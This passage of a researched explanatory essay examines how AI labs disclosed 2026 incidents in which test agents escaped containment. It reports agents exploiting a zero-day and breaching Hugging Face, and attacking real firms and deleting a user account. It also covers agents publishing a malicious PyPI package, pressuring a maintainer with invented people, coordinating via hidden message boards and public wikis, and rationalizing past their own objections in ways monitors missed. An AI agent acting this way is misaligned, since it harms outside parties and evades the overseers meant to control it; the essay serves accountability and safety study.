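# What AI lab incident reports on agent containment failures should disclose, and when

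## What is an agent containment failure, and what is a report on one for?

An agent containment failure is an event in which an AI agent reaches systems, data or people outside the boundary its operators intended, whether it broke through the boundary or found it open. Between July and September 2026, the public learned of several. Agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had entered the systems of outside companies or acted against strangers on the open internet. Most of these organisations published accounts, which differ a good deal in length, timing and candour. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, noted early on in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that each disclosure gave a different level of detail, and it listed the design of a standard disclosure form among its open questions.

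### Agents, sandboxes and evaluations

An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, that carries out a task over many steps. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". The model by itself only produces text. Software around it turns the text into commands, runs them and feeds the results back to the model. This loop went on for roughly 10 to 34 hours in the Anthropic runs that went wrong.

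A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring monitoring, a means of intervention and the capture of evidence as well as isolation. A lab needs that evidence for its report because it can only describe what it recorded. A sandbox is not always sealed. Agents that write software need software packages, so OpenAI gave its sandboxes a route to an internal package service, which could reach the internet.

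An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. Cybersecurity evaluations are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of information (the "flag") on another machine and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. Labs run these tests before release to decide which safeguards a model needs. They switch many safeguards off during the tests because a classifier (a filter that blocks dangerous activity) would stop the model before testers saw the limit of its skill. AISI, which tests models for the British government, also wants conditions close to those a capable human attacker would have.

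However, "switched off" covers several arrangements. Anthropic removed classifiers and its usual monitoring but left the models' safety training in place. OpenAI's agents also ran without the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the automatic review of actions that come with its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later test, the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the production ChatGPT set-up. Readers therefore need the exact configuration to tell how far an incident bears on the product people use.

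The main evidence of a containment failure is the transcript, a record of the agent's run that includes its written reasoning, its actions and what its tools returned. Labs can use transcripts to find an incident long after it happened. Transcripts are weaker evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model's written reasoning does not include everything that influences its actions.

### Four events that headlines call an "escape"

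Raftari (2026) compared the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* and declined to treat them as one "sandbox escape" because the agents got out by different paths. Four kinds of event need to be distinguished, because a report has to explain something different about each.

An agent may cross a boundary by exploiting a software flaw. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used a zero-day, a flaw the vendor does not yet know about, to get from the package service to the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A report on such an event has to identify the flawed product and establish whether a fix exists, because other organisations may be using the product. It also has to explain why there was no second barrier.

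In some containment failures, the boundary was open all along. Anthropic's models reached three real organisations because Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had misconfigured its test environment and left the machines connected to the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a misconfigured sandbox as well. These cases involve little technique to describe, but readers need the history of the mistake: who was responsible for the boundary, who had checked it, how long it stood open and how many other runs passed through it. They also need the wording of the prompt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag and told the models they had no internet access.

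An agent can also misuse access that its operators granted for another purpose. AISI had given its agents internet access to download tools, and one of them used it to offer malicious code to an open-source project and invent people to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that this was "not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment". An account of the sandbox alone would therefore show no fault. A report also has to explain what the operators permitted, why they thought it was safe, and what they told the agent. AISI does so, admitting that nobody had instructed the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) and that it had been too slow to revisit an old judgement about internet access as models improved.

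Finally, an agent may spread inside the lab's own network. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents moved through the company's internal systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. When agents break into another firm, the victim may notice and go public, as Hugging Face did on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion with its own agents. Spread inside a lab has no outside victim to report it, so readers depend on the lab to tell them what the agents could reach, especially model weights, customer data and monitoring systems, and how it knows that their access has ended.

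These kinds of failure can occur together, as an exploited flaw and internal spread did at OpenAI. Other writers classify them differently. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) includes a category for agents that stay inside the sandbox but write a file that a trusted program outside it later runs.

Underneath any such sorting lies the question of how much to put down to the agent and how much to its surroundings. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, puts it as a product:

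*e = a × b*

Here *e* is the probability that an agent produces an effect outside its permitted scope at a given attempt, *a* is the probability that it tries to, and *b* is the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. An *e* of one in a hundred could describe an agent that tries every time against a strong barrier, or one that tries once in a hundred attempts and meets no barrier at all. The first calls for work on the model and the second for work on the network. (The split is not a clean division of blame, as Bouke points out, since what an agent tries depends partly on what its surroundings offer.)

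Published reports rarely contain enough information for the calculation. Bouke audited 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026 and found an open outbound connection in 19 of them. The reports did not give the number of out-of-scope attempts before the successful one or the number the boundary blocked. Nine left it unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and five gave no information on whether it stopped. The audit covers only events that somebody chose to publish, so it is better evidence of the quality of reports than of how often each kind of failure occurs.

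A near miss is an event that crossed or tested a boundary without causing harm outside it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, makes a related distinction between realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, and demonstrated capability. AISI has found no real-world harm from its incident, so on present evidence it was a near miss. A rule that required reports only after harm would not have covered it, even though AISI writes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

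### Six audiences

Affected parties, those whose systems, accounts or data the agent touched, need a report most urgently so that they can change passwords, search their logs and warn their customers. They may have no other way of finding out. For example, the two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not detected the intrusion.

The vendor of a flawed product can fix it for every customer at once. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package service to JFrog, the company that makes it, and helped test the patches. Software security has an established practice for such reports, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo.

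Regulators and legislators can compare incidents across labs and demand evidence that a company would not volunteer. According to IST, after OpenAI's disclosure a US House subcommittee requested a briefing and a group of state attorneys general instructed the company to preserve its records. A law that requires a report usually sets a reporting clock, which is a deadline and the event that starts it running.

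A report gives other labs and evaluators a reason to look for failures of their own. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026, which led Anthropic to start searching its own past evaluations two days later. By the following day, Anthropic had found three intrusions it had not known about, the earliest from April.

Independent researchers can test a lab's explanation against its evidence, even if they have only a few counts. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test its agents were trying to pass, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Bouke calculated from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. The result fits OpenAI's view that seemingly impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour, but it compares tasks and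 cannot show how often a single agent misbehaved. An independent investigation goes further because people outside the lab examine the evidence and publish their own findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, carried out one for OpenAI.

The public comes last in most disclosure plans and has the most varied uses for the information. Customers and voters can use it to judge whether a lab is careful. Others need practical advice, and AISI mainly advised them to keep up basic security and be wary of code from outside contributors. The public also includes volunteers who maintain small software libraries, and in AISI's incident a human maintainer refused the malicious code.

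### Whom to tell, how much and how soon

A notification is a private warning to a particular party, while a public disclosure is a statement that anyone can read. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July, but disclosure does not always follow notification so closely. Irregular told Google in late July that its Gemini model had accessed three real organisations during tests in May. The organisations received a warning, but Google did not at first disclose the incidents publicly because, as Raftari recounts from press reports, it had assessed that the organisations were not damaged. The story came out in September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular had alerted four labs in late July and that each disclosed separately, Google last. Notification may have served the three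 organisations well enough, but it gave researchers and the public no information about what had happened.

A lab's first notice of an incident sets out what the lab knows so far and will probably need correcting. The full report, often called a postmortem, comes later and analyses the incident, its causes and the planned changes. OpenAI (2026) described its statement of 21 July as "preliminary findings", added a week later that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and published the full technical report on 26 August. A defender can act on the notice within hours, but an explanation of causes usually has to wait for the postmortem.

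Labs face a conflict over how much to publish. A precise account of how an agent got through its containment lets other organisations look for the same fault in their own systems, but it may also help attackers find that fault wherever it hasn't been fixed. This added ability to do harm is usually called attacker uplift. Details can also expose victims, which is why Anthropic at first promised only one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest.

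An early report warns people sooner but is more likely to be wrong. Anthropic's first account contained two errors, which the company later attributed to its wish to disclose quickly. First, its search missed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which came to light in August. The company then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million. Second, in July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because, it said, the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that interpretation after a longer analysis found that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own words. By the time Anthropic made this correction, the organisations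 in the first three incidents had known about the intrusions for weeks.

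## What did OpenAI know, and whom did it tell when?

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published dated accounts of the July intrusion, so an outsider can compare what OpenAI knew on a given day with what it had told anyone by then. After escaping their sandbox, OpenAI's agents searched Hugging Face for the answers to the ExploitGym tasks. They used leaked credentials and further flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on 41 of the production workers behind its dataset service, and they took more credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

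### The sequence of events

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which ends with a list of events timed to the minute. The last column shows days before (−) or after (+) OpenAI's public disclosure.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who learned of it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff see an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | One internal team | −56 |
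| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert and let the test run continue | OpenAI's on-call staff | −24 |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the package service | OpenAI's incident responders | −16 |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw | JFrog, the vendor | −15 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI | −14 |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days | −10 to −8 |
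| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes, not knowing the source | The public | −5 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs | OpenAI's security team | −2 |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face | −1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public | 0 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline | The public | +6 |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI updates its statement | The public | +7, +8 |
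| 5 August | OpenAI speaks at the Black Hat security conference | The audience, then the public | +15 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public | +36 |
| 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters reveal a separate episode on a German wiki | The public | +45 |

By 26 May, agents in training runs had found a way to reach the internet through the package service, and they were leaving files there as messages to one another. OpenAI writes that an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access "around the same time". It gives no exact day, so the figure of 56 days is approximate. On 26 May, other agents used the leaked credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI places this activity in an unrelated research workload and has found no evidence linking it to the July breach.

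A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package service. The next day a security tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. Heavy agent activity continued for another week, until it knocked the service out late on 4 July.

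That outage led responders to discover, on 5 July, an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents controlled the service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw the following day. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, or did not see what the agents' communication meant. However, its responders had identified the board eight days before the 5 July discovery, and another team had seen it in May. That information did not reach the people who handled the July outage. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also calculates that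 its automated monitors of the models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if they had covered these tests.

### Hugging Face published first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent had driven the attack from start to finish and that it did not know which model was behind it. It had confirmed that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and had found no tampering with public models. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement, at least four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents might be responsible.

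The notice also described how the investigation worked. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and used AI models to reconstruct the attack from it, which took hours where such work usually takes days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. (After the two companies made contact, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its cyber-capable models.)

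After reading the notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in the package service. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and it told them it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the breach. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

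In its first public statement, OpenAI said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI did detect misbehaving agents by itself, but according to its later report, the alert concerned actions against its own infrastructure that played no part in the Hugging Face breach, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI's monitoring had not caught the breach while it was under way, and it took Hugging Face's records to confirm the connection.

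On 27 July Hugging Face followed its notice with a technical timeline, which said the agent spent "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*). This is the best figure for the length of the intrusion, but it counts only the time inside Hugging Face's systems, and the wider campaign was longer. According to OpenAI, the agents were back on the internet on 8 July, broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, on 9 July, and found usable Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. Another circulating figure, "under 13 hours", covers only the time the agents took to go from running code on one worker to controlling several clusters of machines.

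Hugging Face had to correct its timeline too. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists later edits to the duration of the campaign and the description of the datasets. On 30 July the company also corrected its account of third parties, stating that the maintainers of ExploitGym had taken no part in OpenAI's tests and that an unknown party had set up the application on Modal. The same edit replaced a statement about answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections. None of these corrections affected the advice of 16 July, which users could follow without knowing how long the campaign had lasted or who had set up the application. Dubach thinks the first notice had the right level of certainty because it left open the question of customers' data.

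### Two days or fifty-six

OpenAI connected the 19 July alert with Hugging Face on 20 July, told the company that day, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Measured from the alert, this was fast. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration, although his statement was also part of OpenAI's announcement.

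Counting from the sighting in late May gives about 56 days. That is a harsh measure of public disclosure, because the published record does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew of an outside victim in May, and the sighting looks more important now than it can have looked to a team watching one of many training runs. It is a fairer measure of escalation, the time a warning took to get from the people who saw it to the people who could stop the tests. OpenAI concedes the point in two documents published on 26 August. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post says more strongly that they "should have".

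Between these extremes, the delay before public disclosure was 24 days counting from the alert of 27 June, or 16 counting from the discovery of 5 July. The July date is a reasonable place to start. By then OpenAI had opened a security incident, had evidence that its own agents had taken over an internal service, and considered the flaw serious enough to report to the vendor, JFrog, which it did a day later. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI 15 days after the discovery, but on 5 July it had not yet been breached, so there was no breach to warn it about. If OpenAI made a mistake at this point, it was resuming the tests. An earlier public statement would have helped only if it had led someone to question that decision.

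For Hugging Face, the more natural starting point is the first intrusion into its systems, on 11 July. It learned the source nine days later. By then it had closed the holes and replaced the stolen credentials it knew about, so OpenAI's message came too late to help it contain the attack. Hugging Face did gain an explanation and OpenAI's help in tracing what the agents had done.

If a deadline ran from the moment a company confirmed its own responsibility, OpenAI would count as prompt. So would a company that investigated its early warnings more slowly, because the time it took to make the connection would be excluded. A deadline that ran from any employee's first odd observation would start too early, because a lab running thousands of agents sees odd behaviour constantly and cannot know in advance which instance will matter.

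### What each account added

In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It said the agents had escaped through a flaw in third-party software but did not name the product. The only victim it mentioned was Hugging Face. Its account began with the evaluation that went wrong and left out the events of May, June and early July. Three days later, under pressure from executives across the industry, the company promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026).

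On 28 July OpenAI named JFrog's product, Artifactory, and changed its description of the unreleased model to an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. Customers could have taken the earlier term, "pre-release", to mean that the model would soon reach them. OpenAI also said that the agents had used one of the four accounts on other services to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. It had found a few more accounts in other evaluations, but nothing else on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face breach. The next day it named the outside organizations it was working with: the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research.

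The Black Hat talk on 5 August was the first public account of the message board, and it moved the earliest known events back to early May. Willison's timeline, built from the video, includes the first internet access on 26 May and the outage of 4 July. It omits the team that noticed the access in May, as well as the 27 June alert and the decision to let the run continue.

Both are in the technical report of 26 August, published 36 days after the first disclosure and about three months after the first sighting. Fortune (2026) described the 37-page document as adding a few new items to what OpenAI had already made public. That is a reasonable description of the attack itself, but these items change the assessment of OpenAI's promptness, because until then a reader could have believed that its first real warning came with the outage in July.

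The report also qualified two of the reassurances given in July. The 28 July update had said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. The report disclosed that a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, had regained administrator access to the package service on 19 July. OpenAI notes that this model had different post-training, the late stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The July statement was accurate because it covered only Hugging Face, but a customer waiting for Astra would probably have wanted to know about the package service as well.

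The other reassurance was that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. According to the report, staff said all workloads of that model family were shut down by 23 July, and OpenAI stopped training and running the prototype itself on 25 July. The report adds that on 29 July, a day after the update, staff found another version from the family still in light use and shut it down.

Some of the delay is easy to defend, because the agents' activity ran across many separate tests and the report came out on the same day as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside review by METR and Redwood. But OpenAI's own responders had handled the alert of 27 June, so the company knew about it without five weeks of forensic work and could have mentioned it in July, even without an explanation.

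### The messages on public websites

Nine days after the technical report, the public learned of another episode, this time from Reuters rather than OpenAI. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September) drew on unnamed insiders and on research led by the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. After the Hugging Face breach, the researchers had searched the internet for traces of AI agents, and in August they found them on DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and now held roughly 17,000 posts by agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

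These agents were working on timed web research tasks and left one another answers and tips. Willison (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Test edits appeared on another wiki on 11 May, and posts on DSEWiki began on 24 May. The first person known to have noticed the episode was a volunteer moderator, who started deleting the clutter on 2 June and may well have taken it for ordinary spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and they created backup copies when they saw pages disappearing. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

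OpenAI's technical report dates the "earliest confirmed file written to an external platform" to 26 May, but the wiki posts are older. OpenAI could answer that a wiki edit is not a file, or that its list covers only the events around the Hugging Face breach. Either way, a reader of the list would think the agents first wrote to outside sites later than they did.

The date OpenAI found out is disputed. Reuters' sources said that officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face affair, and that legal advisers, among others, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison points out that this denial is narrow, and it does not address when OpenAI found out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports the researchers' finding that the agents'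 activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the wiki. If those visitors were employees and the stop was the one on 22 June, somebody at OpenAI knew 74 days before the public did, and nearly three weeks before the Hugging Face breach. This is an inference from web traffic. The claim that OpenAI knew for some weeks is better supported, because several insiders made it and OpenAI has not contradicted it.

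OpenAI's public position changed within a day. On 4 September it said that it could not respond to research it had not had a chance to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). On 5 September it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised its own framework for sharing such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* quotes it as saying that it was "past time" to define standards for this. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it had received it. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the July breach whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says that the company refused to answer.

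OpenAI argued that the wiki episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed. The argument has some merit. Its blog post of 26 August had described agents leaving notes "in some external system" that other agents then used to collaborate, and gave an example it called hypothetical but highly representative. However, the post did not name any outside website, so although researchers could learn from it that such behaviour occurred, the owner of an affected site could not have recognised their own case. The wiki episode was also much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, because anyone could edit the wiki's pages. OpenAI's statement on 28 July that it knew of nothing else on that scale or severity may therefore have been true, even if some of its staff already knew about the wiki.

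The researchers published their data with their report, which let others continue the search. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and was sharing more sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) had reported a dozen additional sites, and a day later a group of volunteers put its own total at 14 or more. These attributions are based on the names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused, so they are less certain than the original case, which OpenAI has confirmed.

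Many of the sites were obscure. Reuters listed a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008, the personal pages of two Polish tech workers, and a hobbyist site about text editing software. Reuters wrote to the owners, and none replied.

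## What did Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Meta report?

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for intrusions by its own models, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began. It found three intrusions. A few days later, on 27 July 2026, it began contacting the affected organisations, which had not known about them. Anthropic published an account on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have got onto the internet.

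### Anthropic's first account

All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises in an environment that Irregular had built. Anthropic judged that the one involving Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact. Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack, but a real company had a website under the same name. In four runs, the model got stuck on the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

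Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining case, an unreleased research model could not reach its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into a company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

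Anthropic admitted that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open internet connection, and that both could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. It also disclosed that, early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that releasing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but had then found reasons to dismiss that objection.

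Anthropic considered the models' belief that the internet was simulated arguably reasonable, given what its prompts had told them. It judged the incidents "closer to" an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one that had stopped, but it warned that three incidents could not establish a trend.

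### The incident the first search missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes the January intrusion that the company's first search had missed. During another of Irregular's exercises, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to give up, but a fault in the software Anthropic used to run the test stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. It also looked elsewhere, broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

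The July search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set with internet access. Staff found the missed set in August while gathering material for METR's outside review, before any outsider had examined it. A wider search then covered 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

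That is a much stronger basis for saying there were no more incidents, though it depends on Claude's reading of its own transcripts. Anthropic (2026) found that one of its existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, so the reasoning did not cause the search to miss it.

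### Why Anthropic withdrew its explanation

Anthropic began to change its explanation on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which attributed the incidents to two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. The models had interpreted evidence to suit what they were already doing, and they had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Nine days later, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation entirely, based on a series of experiments.

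In the most direct test, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript after editing the evidence it saw. If it had acted only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, signs that the internet was real should have made it less likely to act outside the sandbox. Researchers added such signs at the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package. The share of replays in which it acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

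Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of real systems when it saw that evidence outside the task. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Researchers also paused the run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.

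These results are good evidence of biased reasoning, but the models' stated beliefs still affected their behavior. When researchers inserted a line saying that the model had reached a live host on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The research model backed off in every replay where researchers had written into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none where they had written that it was simulated. The July account's main error was therefore treating the belief as an honest mistake.

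Opus 4.7 fitted that account least well, because it recognised that the company was real and assumed it had permission to attack. A notice that access was not permitted reduced how often it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, while further evidence that the company was real had no effect.

The research model's restraint in the original run was encouraging, but it may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

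Anthropic based all of this on its own analysis of a handful of transcripts. Other AI models did much of the grading, and staff could not check every result by hand. Comparisons between conditions, such as those above, are more reliable than the individual percentages.

### What else the September assessment added

Anthropic's wish to disclose quickly is a fair explanation for the missing experiments, but some of what it added in September didn't require any experiments. In July, Anthropic described the damage at the real company as stolen credentials and access to a database. In September, it added that Opus 4.7 had downloaded all the users' email addresses, pulled their chat histories and deleted a user account. Anthropic already had the transcript showing those actions in July, and the company's customers would have had good reason to care about them.

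Other additions could only have come from inside Anthropic. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because staff found it much more usable and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. It is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

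Anthropic also corrected two details in the assessment a day after publishing it. PyPI had removed the package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, so the July account had been closer on the timing than the original assessment. The research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

Corrections also reach readers more slowly than first explanations. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, had reported the July view without the words "closer to", which made a comparison read as a firm conclusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September assessment itself, but still stated in its opening that the environment had lied by accident "and the model believed it". Anthropic had published the assessment partly to withdraw that claim.

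### One transcript and a promise of criteria

Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. On 30 July it had promised to release it within a week, but it announced the release in the 9 September assessment, apparently about five weeks late. Outsiders can now check Anthropic's interpretation of the PyPI incident against the transcript line by line. For the other three incidents, they have excerpts and charts, plus whatever METR eventually publishes.

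In the same assessment, Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". A month later, on 9 October, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) as part of an effort to issue more frequent standalone reports. The report covers milder events from testing and internal use. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool.

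Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The report's introduction explains these omissions but does not set out the promised criteria. Anthropic published events with "minimal real-world impact", which suggests a low threshold. But until Anthropic states its threshold, readers cannot tell whether a type of event is missing because it never happened or because it did not qualify.

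### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then, agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

The report is useful partly because it gives the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. AISI had run its challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI also gives the number of runs for each of these models, so readers can calculate that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). These rates are not cleanly comparable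 because the runs affected one another. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

AISI described its own design errors in some detail. A mistake in the task prompt led agents in some runs to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation, and the alert came from general security tools. AISI did not treat these errors as a full explanation, because agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It also reported that no agent had tried to attack AISI's own systems.

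AISI was more cautious than Anthropic about what the agents believed. It wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it called its evidence mixed. Anthropic published six days after identifying its incidents and AISI published seven days after its alert, so speed alone does not explain Anthropic's mistake. Anthropic could have published the facts just as quickly and left the question of belief open.

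Before publishing, AISI contacted the affected parties, including GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before publication, and issued its own statement alongside AISI's. According to that statement (OpenAI, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and had put a server carrying attack code on the open internet, though the set-up did not work. These details make the two actions easier to judge than AISI's summary does.

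### One contractor, several labs

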